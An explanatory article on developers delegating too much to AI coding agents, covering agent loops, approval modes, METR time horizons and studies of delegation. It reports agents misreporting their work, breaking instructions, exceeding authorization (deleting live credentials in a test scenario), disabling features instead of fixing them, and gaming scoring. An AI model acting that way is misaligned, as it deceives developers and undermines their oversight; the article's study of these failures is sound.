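# Overreach in agentic coding tools: why developers delegate too much and whether tool design can discourage it

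## What is a coding agent, and when does a developer ask too much of one?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task in plain language, plans an approach, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Programmers who work with agents write less code by hand and spend more time deciding what to delegate and whether to accept the results. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 19 experienced developers using their usual agents on their own projects, describes this job as supervision. It adapts its framework from an older one for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots.

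Overreach is a mistake in how a developer supervises a coding agent. The developer delegates work that the agent can't reliably complete or that the developer can't check.

### How an agent works

Earlier tools left less room for this mistake because a person had to move each piece of code into the project and had at least a chance to look at it first. Code completion proposes the next line or few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each proposal. A chat assistant answers a question with a block of code, which the programmer copies into the project, runs and repairs. Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, compared 90 tools and traced the move from completion to chat to agents. Agents can add code to a project without a person accepting or copying each piece. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, defines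 coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that is then "compiled, executed, tested or otherwise exercised by tools in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the agent loop works in Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or a message to the developer. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A message ends the turn and returns control to the developer. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

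Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how Claude Code responds to a request to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. Larger tasks add a planning step near the start and a report at the end, but the cycle is the same.

The basic loop doesn't check that the work is done. The turn ends when the agent sends a closing message, whether or not that message is true. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Running tests inside the loop helps, though the agent may have written those tests itself. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes,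 the agent had misreported the state of its work. That figure is a share of complaints rather than sessions, and it includes only the false reports that somebody noticed.

A model can also take in only so much text at once. When a long turn brings a session near that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so a condition stated at the start of a big request may be gone by the time the agent reaches the part it applied to.

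### Adding a password reset

Suppose a small web shop has customer accounts and a login page, but no way to recover a forgotten password. Its owner, who also maintains the code, opens an agent and types "add a password reset". This is a one-shot request, which gives the agent the whole task in a single prompt.

If the owner has switched on a planning mode, the agent first reads the login code and the mail settings and proposes an approach without editing anything. The plan might list a database table for reset tokens, a page for requesting the link, a page for choosing a new password, and some tests. A reset token is the long random string in the emailed link, which shows that the visitor controls the mailbox. The owner then reviews the plan, a step called plan approval. The menu in Anthropic's *Permission modes* lets the owner approve the plan and leave the agent to carry on alone, approve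 it but check each edit, or keep planning. A plan is quick to read, but one that seems sound can still leave out the fact that tokens need to expire.

Once the agent starts work, it eventually needs to run a command that alters the shop's database. Under manual settings, it stops and shows a permission prompt, and the owner's decision to allow or refuse the command is called action approval. Approval matters more for the database than for the code, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database.

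Many developers find the prompts tiresome and choose an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. A second model (the classifier) reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic advises against treating auto mode as "a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

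The agent also writes tests, short programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. When the tests pass, the agent reports that the password reset is ready. The owner can now open the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. On a team, the change would normally go into a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. Colleagues examine the proposal before the change is added, a step called code review.

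Much of the argument about agents confuses action approval, which means deciding whether a command may run, with code review, which means checking whether the resulting code is right. The owner could approve forty commands in an afternoon without reading a line of code, and a classifier that looks for dangerous commands does not check whether a reset link expires.

The owner could also have used incremental delegation, which means splitting the task and checking each part before starting the next. The first request might cover only creating and storing tokens, and the next only the email. The total amount of code may be no smaller, but each diff has one subject, so the owner knows what to look for.

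### What the agent can finish and what the developer can check

The reliability limit, the first half of the definition of overreach, depends on the model as well as the task. Willison (2026) reports on a team that gives its agents extreme autonomy and says a recent model, Claude Fable 5, made this possible. When the same team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, the agent turned off every insecure feature and marked each one to be switched on again later. Researchers often express the reliability limit as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The usual rate is 50%, which is below what most people would call reliable.

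The checking limit depends on the developer, and password resets show why it should be treated separately. A password reset looks easy to build, but the *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, describes it as a common source of vulnerabilities. The site should give the same reply, in the same time, whether or not an account exists for the address, so that an attacker can't find out who has an account. Reset tokens should be random, long, single-use and short-lived. The site should not build the reset link from the Host header, because an attacker can forge that part of the incoming request and make the emailed link lead to their own server. After a reset, the site should end the customer's existing sessions or offer to do so, since an attacker may already be logged in.

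Now suppose the owner tries the new feature. The email arrives, the link opens, the new password works. A version whose tokens never expire would behave in exactly the same way, and so would one that lets a customer, or a thief, use the same link twice. These are silent defects, faults that pass the available checks and show only on closer examination. PentesterLab's *Password Reset Code Review and Pentest Checklist* draws the same contrast for security testers: probing the running site may reveal some of the problems, while reading the source code gives fuller coverage. (Reading only helps a person who knows what a token is supposed to do.)

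So a task can be within one limit but beyond the other. If the agent gets everything right, and the owner, who has never worked on login code, clicks through the pages and accepts the change, the task was within the reliability limit but beyond the checking limit. This is overreach even though nothing has gone wrong, because the owner would have accepted the version with reusable tokens on the same evidence.

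A developer can also ask too much of an agent but still be able to catch its mistakes. Suppose a specialist in login systems asks an agent to replace the reset feature across an old application with several separate login routes, and the agent misses one of the routes. The specialist sees the gap in the diff and sends the work back. The task was too ambitious for the agent, but the mistake wasted perhaps an hour. The damage is greater when the agent gets it wrong and nobody involved can tell.

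### Vibe coding and overeager agents

Overreach is different from vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI and running the result without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term in a February 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduces. He described accepting every change, no longer reading diffs and pasting error messages back in until they went away. He limited the practice to "throwaway weekend projects", for which he called it "not too bad". A month later, in a reply to Willison (2025), he added that this was rare in practice and that "more often I still look at the code".

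People then began using the term much more broadly. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that they now apply it to everything from weekend hacks to disciplined work under human oversight. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, uses it only when nobody looks at the code, and uses "agentic programming" when an agent writes the code and a programmer reviews it.

A person who vibe codes a toy for private use has not meaningfully overreached, because the toy only has to mostly work and running it is an adequate check of that. Once the toy has customers and stores passwords, running it no longer checks what matters. Professionals do not always keep vibe coding separate from supervised engineering. Willison reported in May 2026 that the two had begun to converge in his own work, and called the realisation disturbing.

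Agents sometimes do more than the developer asked, which is a separate problem. Tang and colleagues found this in 10.2% of their episodes and, confusingly, call it "Self-Initiated Overreach". *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a problem of authorization rather than ability. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks for a small folder to be tidied, and the agent deletes the only copy of the live system's credentials along with the rubbish. Claude Code exceeded its authorization in 17.1% of the paired test scenarios when the prompt didn't state what it was allowed to touch, and in none of them when it did. In the web shop, the equivalent would be an agent that also rewrites the login page when the owner asked only for a password reset.

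Extra changes still bear on overreach, because somebody has to read them. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that on one set of Python tasks the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. That ratio overstates the problem, since 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% were documentation. To measure how much of the code was unnecessary, they removed each block in turn and reran the task's tests. About 11% of the agents' blocks made no difference to the result, a slightly lower share than in the developers' own patches. Task tests miss things, though, and a stricter check favoured the developers. On a second benchmark, with longer tasks that mostly involved building features, 58% of the extra edits were code, so the extra edits there were less likely to be harmless.

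### The argument about design

In *Beyond the IDE*, Beck argues that programmers' existing tools suit people who write carefully and review quickly, and that AI has reversed this pattern. The fuller design argument is that current tools make it as easy to request a whole feature as a single function, and easier to accept the result than to read it. According to this argument, a review-oriented interface that divides work into checkable parts and asks for the developer's judgment at chosen points would keep requests closer to what the agent can finish and the developer can check. Fewer silent defects would then reach working software, and the savings would outweigh the time developers spend on review.

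One objection is that the costlier mistake runs the other way: developers underuse agents, and every extra stop wastes the capacity of a system that would have got the job right. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. (Keener users may simply be the ones who switch it on, and a pull request is not yet a good change.)

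The other objection is that people are unlikely to catch the mistakes agents make. In an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands at the permission prompt, while the automated check blocked 89%. The experiment tested action approval, so the result may not carry over to code review. But if a developer who reads the web shop's diff usually misses the reusable token too, an interface that requires more reading will mostly add delay. And if a test or a second model usually finds it, the owner may not need to read the diff at all.

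## How large a task can a coding agent complete reliably?

Whether developers ask too much or too little of coding agents depends first on how much an agent can finish without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. That paper puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model that spring, at around 110 minutes. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached up to about 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

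The 27-hour figure, though it equals more than three working days, does not mean that a developer can hand an agent three days of work and expect it back finished.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though METR uses expert estimates for some tasks. Each agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the runs, and human reviewers look at any in which the agent seems to have cheated the scoring.

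METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes with probability p:

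t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

If h is 27 hours and b is 1, a round value chosen for easy arithmetic, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, 95% on tasks of about 85 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures are illustrative because the steepness differs between models, but they show roughly how fast the safe task size shrinks as the required reliability rises. METR charts an 80% horizon beside the 50% one. It doesn't offer a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

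A 50% horizon is an average over tasks on which the agent's success rate varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again can therefore fix only some of the failures. A developer who knew in advance which kind of task they had would do much better than 50%, but they can't learn that from the horizon.

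METR measures a task's length by timing people who have no prior knowledge of the project, and it compares them to new hires or freelancers. If the owner of the web shop could add a password reset in two hours and a capable newcomer would need five, the task counts as five hours. The agent's horizon is therefore shorter than the published figure when measured in the owner's time.

The exact time horizons are also uncertain, and deserve less confidence than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without assuming that the human completion times were known precisely. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them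 by 28–47%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another part of the method, the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. If this holds for ordinary project work, cutting a half-hour task into three-minute pieces does little for the agent's reliability, while cutting up a five-hour task should help a good deal. (Small pieces may still be easier for the developer to check, which is a different benefit.)

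### Why long tasks fail more often

Suppose a task has ten steps, each building on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 36%. For a 90% chance of getting all ten steps right, the agent needs to be right about 99% of the time on each.

This multiplication assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands how the web shop stores login sessions will probably botch every step that touches them, while one that understands will probably get them all right. If each step still succeeds 95% of the time overall, clustering raises the chance of a run without mistakes, up to 95% if all the failures fall in the same few runs. The chance would fall to 50% if no run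 ever contained more than one mistake. GPT-5's record of always passing some tasks and always failing others suggests clustering. So does the study of real sessions by Tang and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, which found that a session had a 52% chance of containing a problem if the previous session in the same project had one, and a 34% chance otherwise.

Agents also fix their own mistakes, which changes the calculation much more. If the agent repairs half of its failed steps, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing all ten steps correctly rises to about 78%. If it repairs four in five, the chance is about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use.

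But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. A mistyped command produces an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. A reset token that never expires produces no error, so the agent has nothing to react to unless somebody wrote a test for expiry. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the agent made about a fifth of the logged fixes to malformed commands and tool calls without being prompted. Across all kinds of problem, the figure was 3%. Neither number is the agent's overall rate of self-correction, because both leave out mistakes it fixed before the developer had anything to complain about. The difference still indicates, though, that self-correction works best on faults that produce visible errors.

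### When someone has to use the result

METR built its main task suite so that a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. Most project work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a judgment of the work as a whole, using 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. Agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole. The models in that trial are now old, but newer benchmarks address the same question.

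In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an AI-written change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the shared code). This standard covers much of what a test can miss, such as whether the change fits the way the rest of the project works. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The 27-hour horizon comes from different tasks, so comparing it with this seemingly low score doesn't show the effect of the stricter standard.

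The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects, including work outside software, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even with the best of these agents, a client would have received worse work than the freelancer's on most projects.

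Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested the agents on its own work and graded them by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

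Most of Epoch's tasks aren't ordinary software engineering, so the scores don't transfer directly to work like adding features to a web shop. The models' mistakes are more relevant. They relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with those habits is a poor judge of when it has finished, yet in the basic agent loop the agent decides when to stop.

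### How agents fail in real projects

Benchmarks give the agent a fixed task and definition of success, but in ordinary use developers change their minds, leave things out and object to the results. Tang and colleagues studied those objections in chat logs from 1,639 code repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Developers had exported some of the logs and published them with their code. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who had agreed to public logging.

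A language model extracted episodes from each session where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the conversation didn't support them. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be real. Another round of labelling sorted the episodes into the categories below. An episode could belong to more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

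| What went wrong | All episodes | In code editors | In the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
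| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code was the fourth most common problem. More often, the agent did something other than what the developer had asked for or meant. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Another developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and got infinite scrolling. The request allowed either, and 44% of the misreadings followed a gap like this in the instructions. A longer request has more room for such gaps, which the agent fills with plausible guesses.

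The terminal column matters for large delegations because developers tend to use terminal agents for broader tasks and editor agents for closer collaboration. Half of the terminal episodes were broken instructions. Episodes occurred about once every 20 developer messages in the terminal, compared with once every eight in an editor. The terminal agents may have done better, or their users may have been watching less closely. The study can't separate these explanations because the two settings also involved different agents and different work.

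In 90.5% of episodes, developers lost only effort and trust, and nearly all the actual damage was easy to reverse. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 5.5% the developer took over. Tang and colleagues warn against reading the low damage as a sign that agents are safe, since developers were catching problems before they spread.

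Like the false reports, the other categories include only faults that developers noticed, and they also leave out any that developers fixed by hand without complaining. The study probably undercounts faulty code most, because small bugs are easy to fix in an editor. Defects that developers didn't notice or report could be common and have little effect on the table's figures.

Another way to estimate an agent's success is to measure how much of its code developers keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,000 terminal sessions and found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Tang and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of friction. Some of the other 56% must have been experiments, first drafts that the agent improved, or features that the developer decided against, so the figure doesn't show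 that all of it was bad. Code that survives can also be wrong, as when a password reset with reusable tokens is committed because nobody looked closely. The safest reading is that projects end up keeping much less than agents first produce, even when developers use these tools regularly.

### An uneven limit that keeps moving

A model's reliability limit varies widely by type of work, even within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, eWeek's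 *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI. That would put the OpenAI figure at about 12 minutes.

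This gap seems implausibly large. The 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction, and METR's November results put even the 50% horizon at no more than about 27 hours, so the measured 80% horizon must be well below 26.7 hours. Real workloads also include requests that nobody could fulfil, and even a small share of those sharply lowers an 80% horizon. Still, an agent that completes under half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided falls far short of one that completes half of 27-hour tasks, and no plausible correction fully explains the difference. Naam is right that developers shouldn't plan real work around a benchmark horizon.

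In its update, METR found a similar divide between checkable work and work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, because model developers can train them on automatic feedback. A developer who has seen an agent do very well on a well-tested library may then expect too much of it on a feature whose requirements are mostly unwritten.

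The limit also moves quickly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a developer relying on impressions from six months ago would assume a horizon about a third of today's. Even specialists have trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too conservative. One new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had raised the best measured horizon from about five hours to about twelve, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra noted that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, and that agents had already completed some well-specified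 projects that would take a person weeks or months.

METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the forecast that Cotra had disowned. The tasks had become harder by then, so this doesn't establish which of the two views was better. But it shows that the limit is hard to track, even for someone who follows the measurements professionally. Most developers have only their own projects as evidence, and they misjudge even how much faster the tools make them.

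Newer models don't improve evenly either. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in Epoch's October trial, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged the same in November. Anthropic's entry rose from 65% to 82% over the same month. If the two rounds are comparable, upgrading helped developers using Anthropic's model a lot on this kind of work but didn't help those using Astra.

The kinds of mistakes developers object to have also changed. Tang and colleagues found that objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned agents breaking instructions or making false reports, while the share about faulty code shrank. A developer who learned to supervise agents in early 2025 may have learned to look for code that crashes and to check less carefully when the code runs.

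Past experience with agents can therefore lead developers to underestimate or overestimate what the current one can do. The shop owner who saw last year's agent break the login page may now be splitting up work that the current agent would finish in one go. But seeing the current agent move the whole shop to a new framework in an afternoon, with every test passing, is still weak evidence that it will make the reset tokens expire.

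## Do developers hand over more than the agent can do?

Some developers hand over more than the agent can do, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. To count cases of overreach, a researcher would need to know what each developer asked for, how likely the agent was to get it right, and whether the developer could have spotted a failure. Existing studies record one or two of these at most. They give some idea of which developers are most likely to overreach, and they suggest that the size of the request matters less than one might expect.

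### One request or several

The most direct comparison of large and small requests comes from a Microsoft study, *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers watched 19 of the company's developers use Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in projects they had already contributed to. Only three of the developers had used Cursor before. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers asked the developers to try the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand.

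The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the issue was valid, and solved 16 of the other 29. Ten developers made one-shot requests, pasting in the whole issue description, while others delegated the work incrementally. One-shot requests succeeded on 38% of issues and incremental delegation on 83%.

That gap is less reliable than it looks. Kumar and colleagues don't give the counts behind the two percentages, and 29 issues and 16 successes can't be divided into two groups that produce both, so some issues must have counted towards both rates or neither. The strategies did overlap, because a developer might guide the agent step by step after a one-shot request came back incomplete. The 83% could represent 10 successes in 12 issues, in which case the rate would have been 58% if three of those successes had been failures.

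The developers also chose their own strategies, and those who worked in steps had other habits that might have helped. They read the existing code themselves on 15 of 18 issues, while the others did so on 9 of 15. Their requests for code also more often included knowledge that the agent couldn't have found in the issue (64% compared with 47%). The type of issue may have mattered too, since developers fixed all five bugs confined to the user interface but only 5 of 13 other bugs.

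One bias may work in the opposite direction. A participant who had used Cursor before described trusting the agent with contained issues and steering it through those that touched several parts of the code. If others worked this way, incremental delegation did better despite being used on harder issues.

In this study, success meant that the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, sometimes after further testing or configuration outside the session. A patch with an unnoticed defect would therefore have counted as a success under either strategy.

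Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question under controlled conditions, with 12 recent models and 61 tasks. A program played the developer. It gave the agent the requirements all at once, in stages, or in stages with reports of failures and up to two corrections per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three cases.

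| Tasks completed | All at once | In stages | In stages, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |

Splitting the work still helped, and here a developer's other habits can't explain the difference. But GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, gained the least. It completed 36 tasks in one go and 44 with stages and corrections, a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 45 in Kumar and colleagues' study. Better models probably explain some of the smaller gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much. The all-at-once condition was generous because few developers write down every requirement before they start. The staged conditions were also generous because the benchmark's designers knew what the finished feature looked like when they chose the stages.

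Working in stages also created problems, as 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed failed at a later check. A developer who checks only the new parts would miss those failures. Reporting a failure didn't reliably fix it, and only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections.

### Developers who work in small steps

Many professionals already keep their requests small. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. The observed developers typically had the agent carry out about two steps per prompt. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at once. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change.

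The survey respondents described similar limits. Thirty-three said agents were suitable for small or simple tasks, and one disagreed. For complex tasks, 3 said agents were suitable and 16 said they weren't. Five thought agents could produce code on the first try that needed no changes or checking, while 23 thought they couldn't. Nobody said agents were ready to work with complete autonomy.

The paper's title is too sweeping, though. All four developers who didn't review every change were working outside their expertise. One wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. The other three let the agent drive the implementation, watched its decisions and judged the result largely by running it. One of these three, who was building a login system, reviewed the plan, worked through it in small steps and refused some of the software packages the agent proposed, but then checked the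 result through the user interface instead of the diff. The owner of the web shop would miss a reusable reset token by checking the same way.

People probably take more care than usual when researchers are watching, and only 6% of the developers invited to the survey responded. But Huang and colleagues deliberately sought respondents active on AI projects, who might delegate more than most.

Logs of ordinary use show how developers work when no researcher is watching. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Only 5.9% of their messages were requests for something new, while 24.8% were requests for changes to existing or in-progress code. Developers tended to start with a rough request and refine it as they saw the results.

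This is weak evidence of restraint. A developer could ask for an entire booking site in one message and spend the next ten adjusting its colours, and the log would contain one new request and ten refinements. Karpathy's habit of pasting back error messages would also look like a series of small steps, and pasted error logs appeared in 8.8% of messages. The logs don't show whether anybody read the code between requests.

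Some sessions look like large handovers. In 460 of the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages (9.5%), the developer typically set out a task and then sent a long run of messages such as "continue". *Programming by Chat* likens this pattern to vibe coding, although its session categories weren't sharply separated. The figure shouldn't be read as a rate for professionals, because two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor and the study left out terminal agents, which developers tend to give their broadest tasks.

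### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the subject

Anthropic has the most data on terminal agents because it can observe how people use Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Tang and colleagues, in their study of developers' objections, cite a similar interruption rate of 5% for the users in *SWE-chat*.

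Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits the most common reason for interrupting, which was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). But a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt without interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may reflect the move to auto-approve. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and perhaps trusted it more from the start.

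These figures concern action approval, so they can't show whether experienced users read less of the code. More worrying, the same study found that among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Even so, people seem to supervise individual actions least on the tasks where an agent is most likely to fail.

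Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand, which is different from knowing the tool. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert on a bookkeeping script if they knew exactly which rules it had to enforce.

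Novices handed over less at a time, with each prompt setting off about five actions, compared with 12 for experts. Still, only 15% of their sessions ended in verified success, against 28–33% for users whom Claude rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These differences in outcome remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. Profession mattered much less. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

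A rule against large requests would miss much of the problem, because a novice can overreach with a single small feature, while an expert can hand over a substantial piece of work and judge the result.

A session counts as a "verified" success if the transcript contains a sign that the work succeeded, such as a passing test, a commit or a confirming message from the user. Experts may score higher simply because they are more likely to run tests and commit code. Claude also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert in a session that is going well. The web shop's flawed password reset would count as a verified success if the owner tried it and wrote "works, thanks". If novices miss more defects of this kind, the real gap between novices and experts is wider than the reported one.

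### Two projects that had to start again

Experienced developers overreach too, and two have described how it happened. Their accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they give details that the large datasets lack.

Antoine van der Lee's *The “One More Prompt” risk of agentic coding* describes using an agent to build an editor for the screenshots and videos that users record in RocketSim, a tool for testing iPhone apps on a simulator. Van der Lee planned carefully but then kept prompting, often just before lunch or a dog walk, to fix one more bug or add one more improvement. Instead of reviewing the code properly, van der Lee settled for "If it works, it works." The resulting pull request added 13,758 lines and removed 1,057.

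Testing then showed that parts of the editor ran badly or weren't what van der Lee had in mind, and that the last prompts had broken more than they fixed. Van der Lee started the feature over, keeping the oversized version as a reference. Each new agent looked for the smallest next change to copy across, and van der Lee read every file before merging it. A few of the new pull requests still touched more than 20 files, but each had a single purpose. (Van der Lee sells a course on working with agents, which is a reason to want a tidy lesson.)

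Here, most of the excess delegation came from small requests that accumulated without review, so a researcher counting steps per prompt would have seen nothing unusual.

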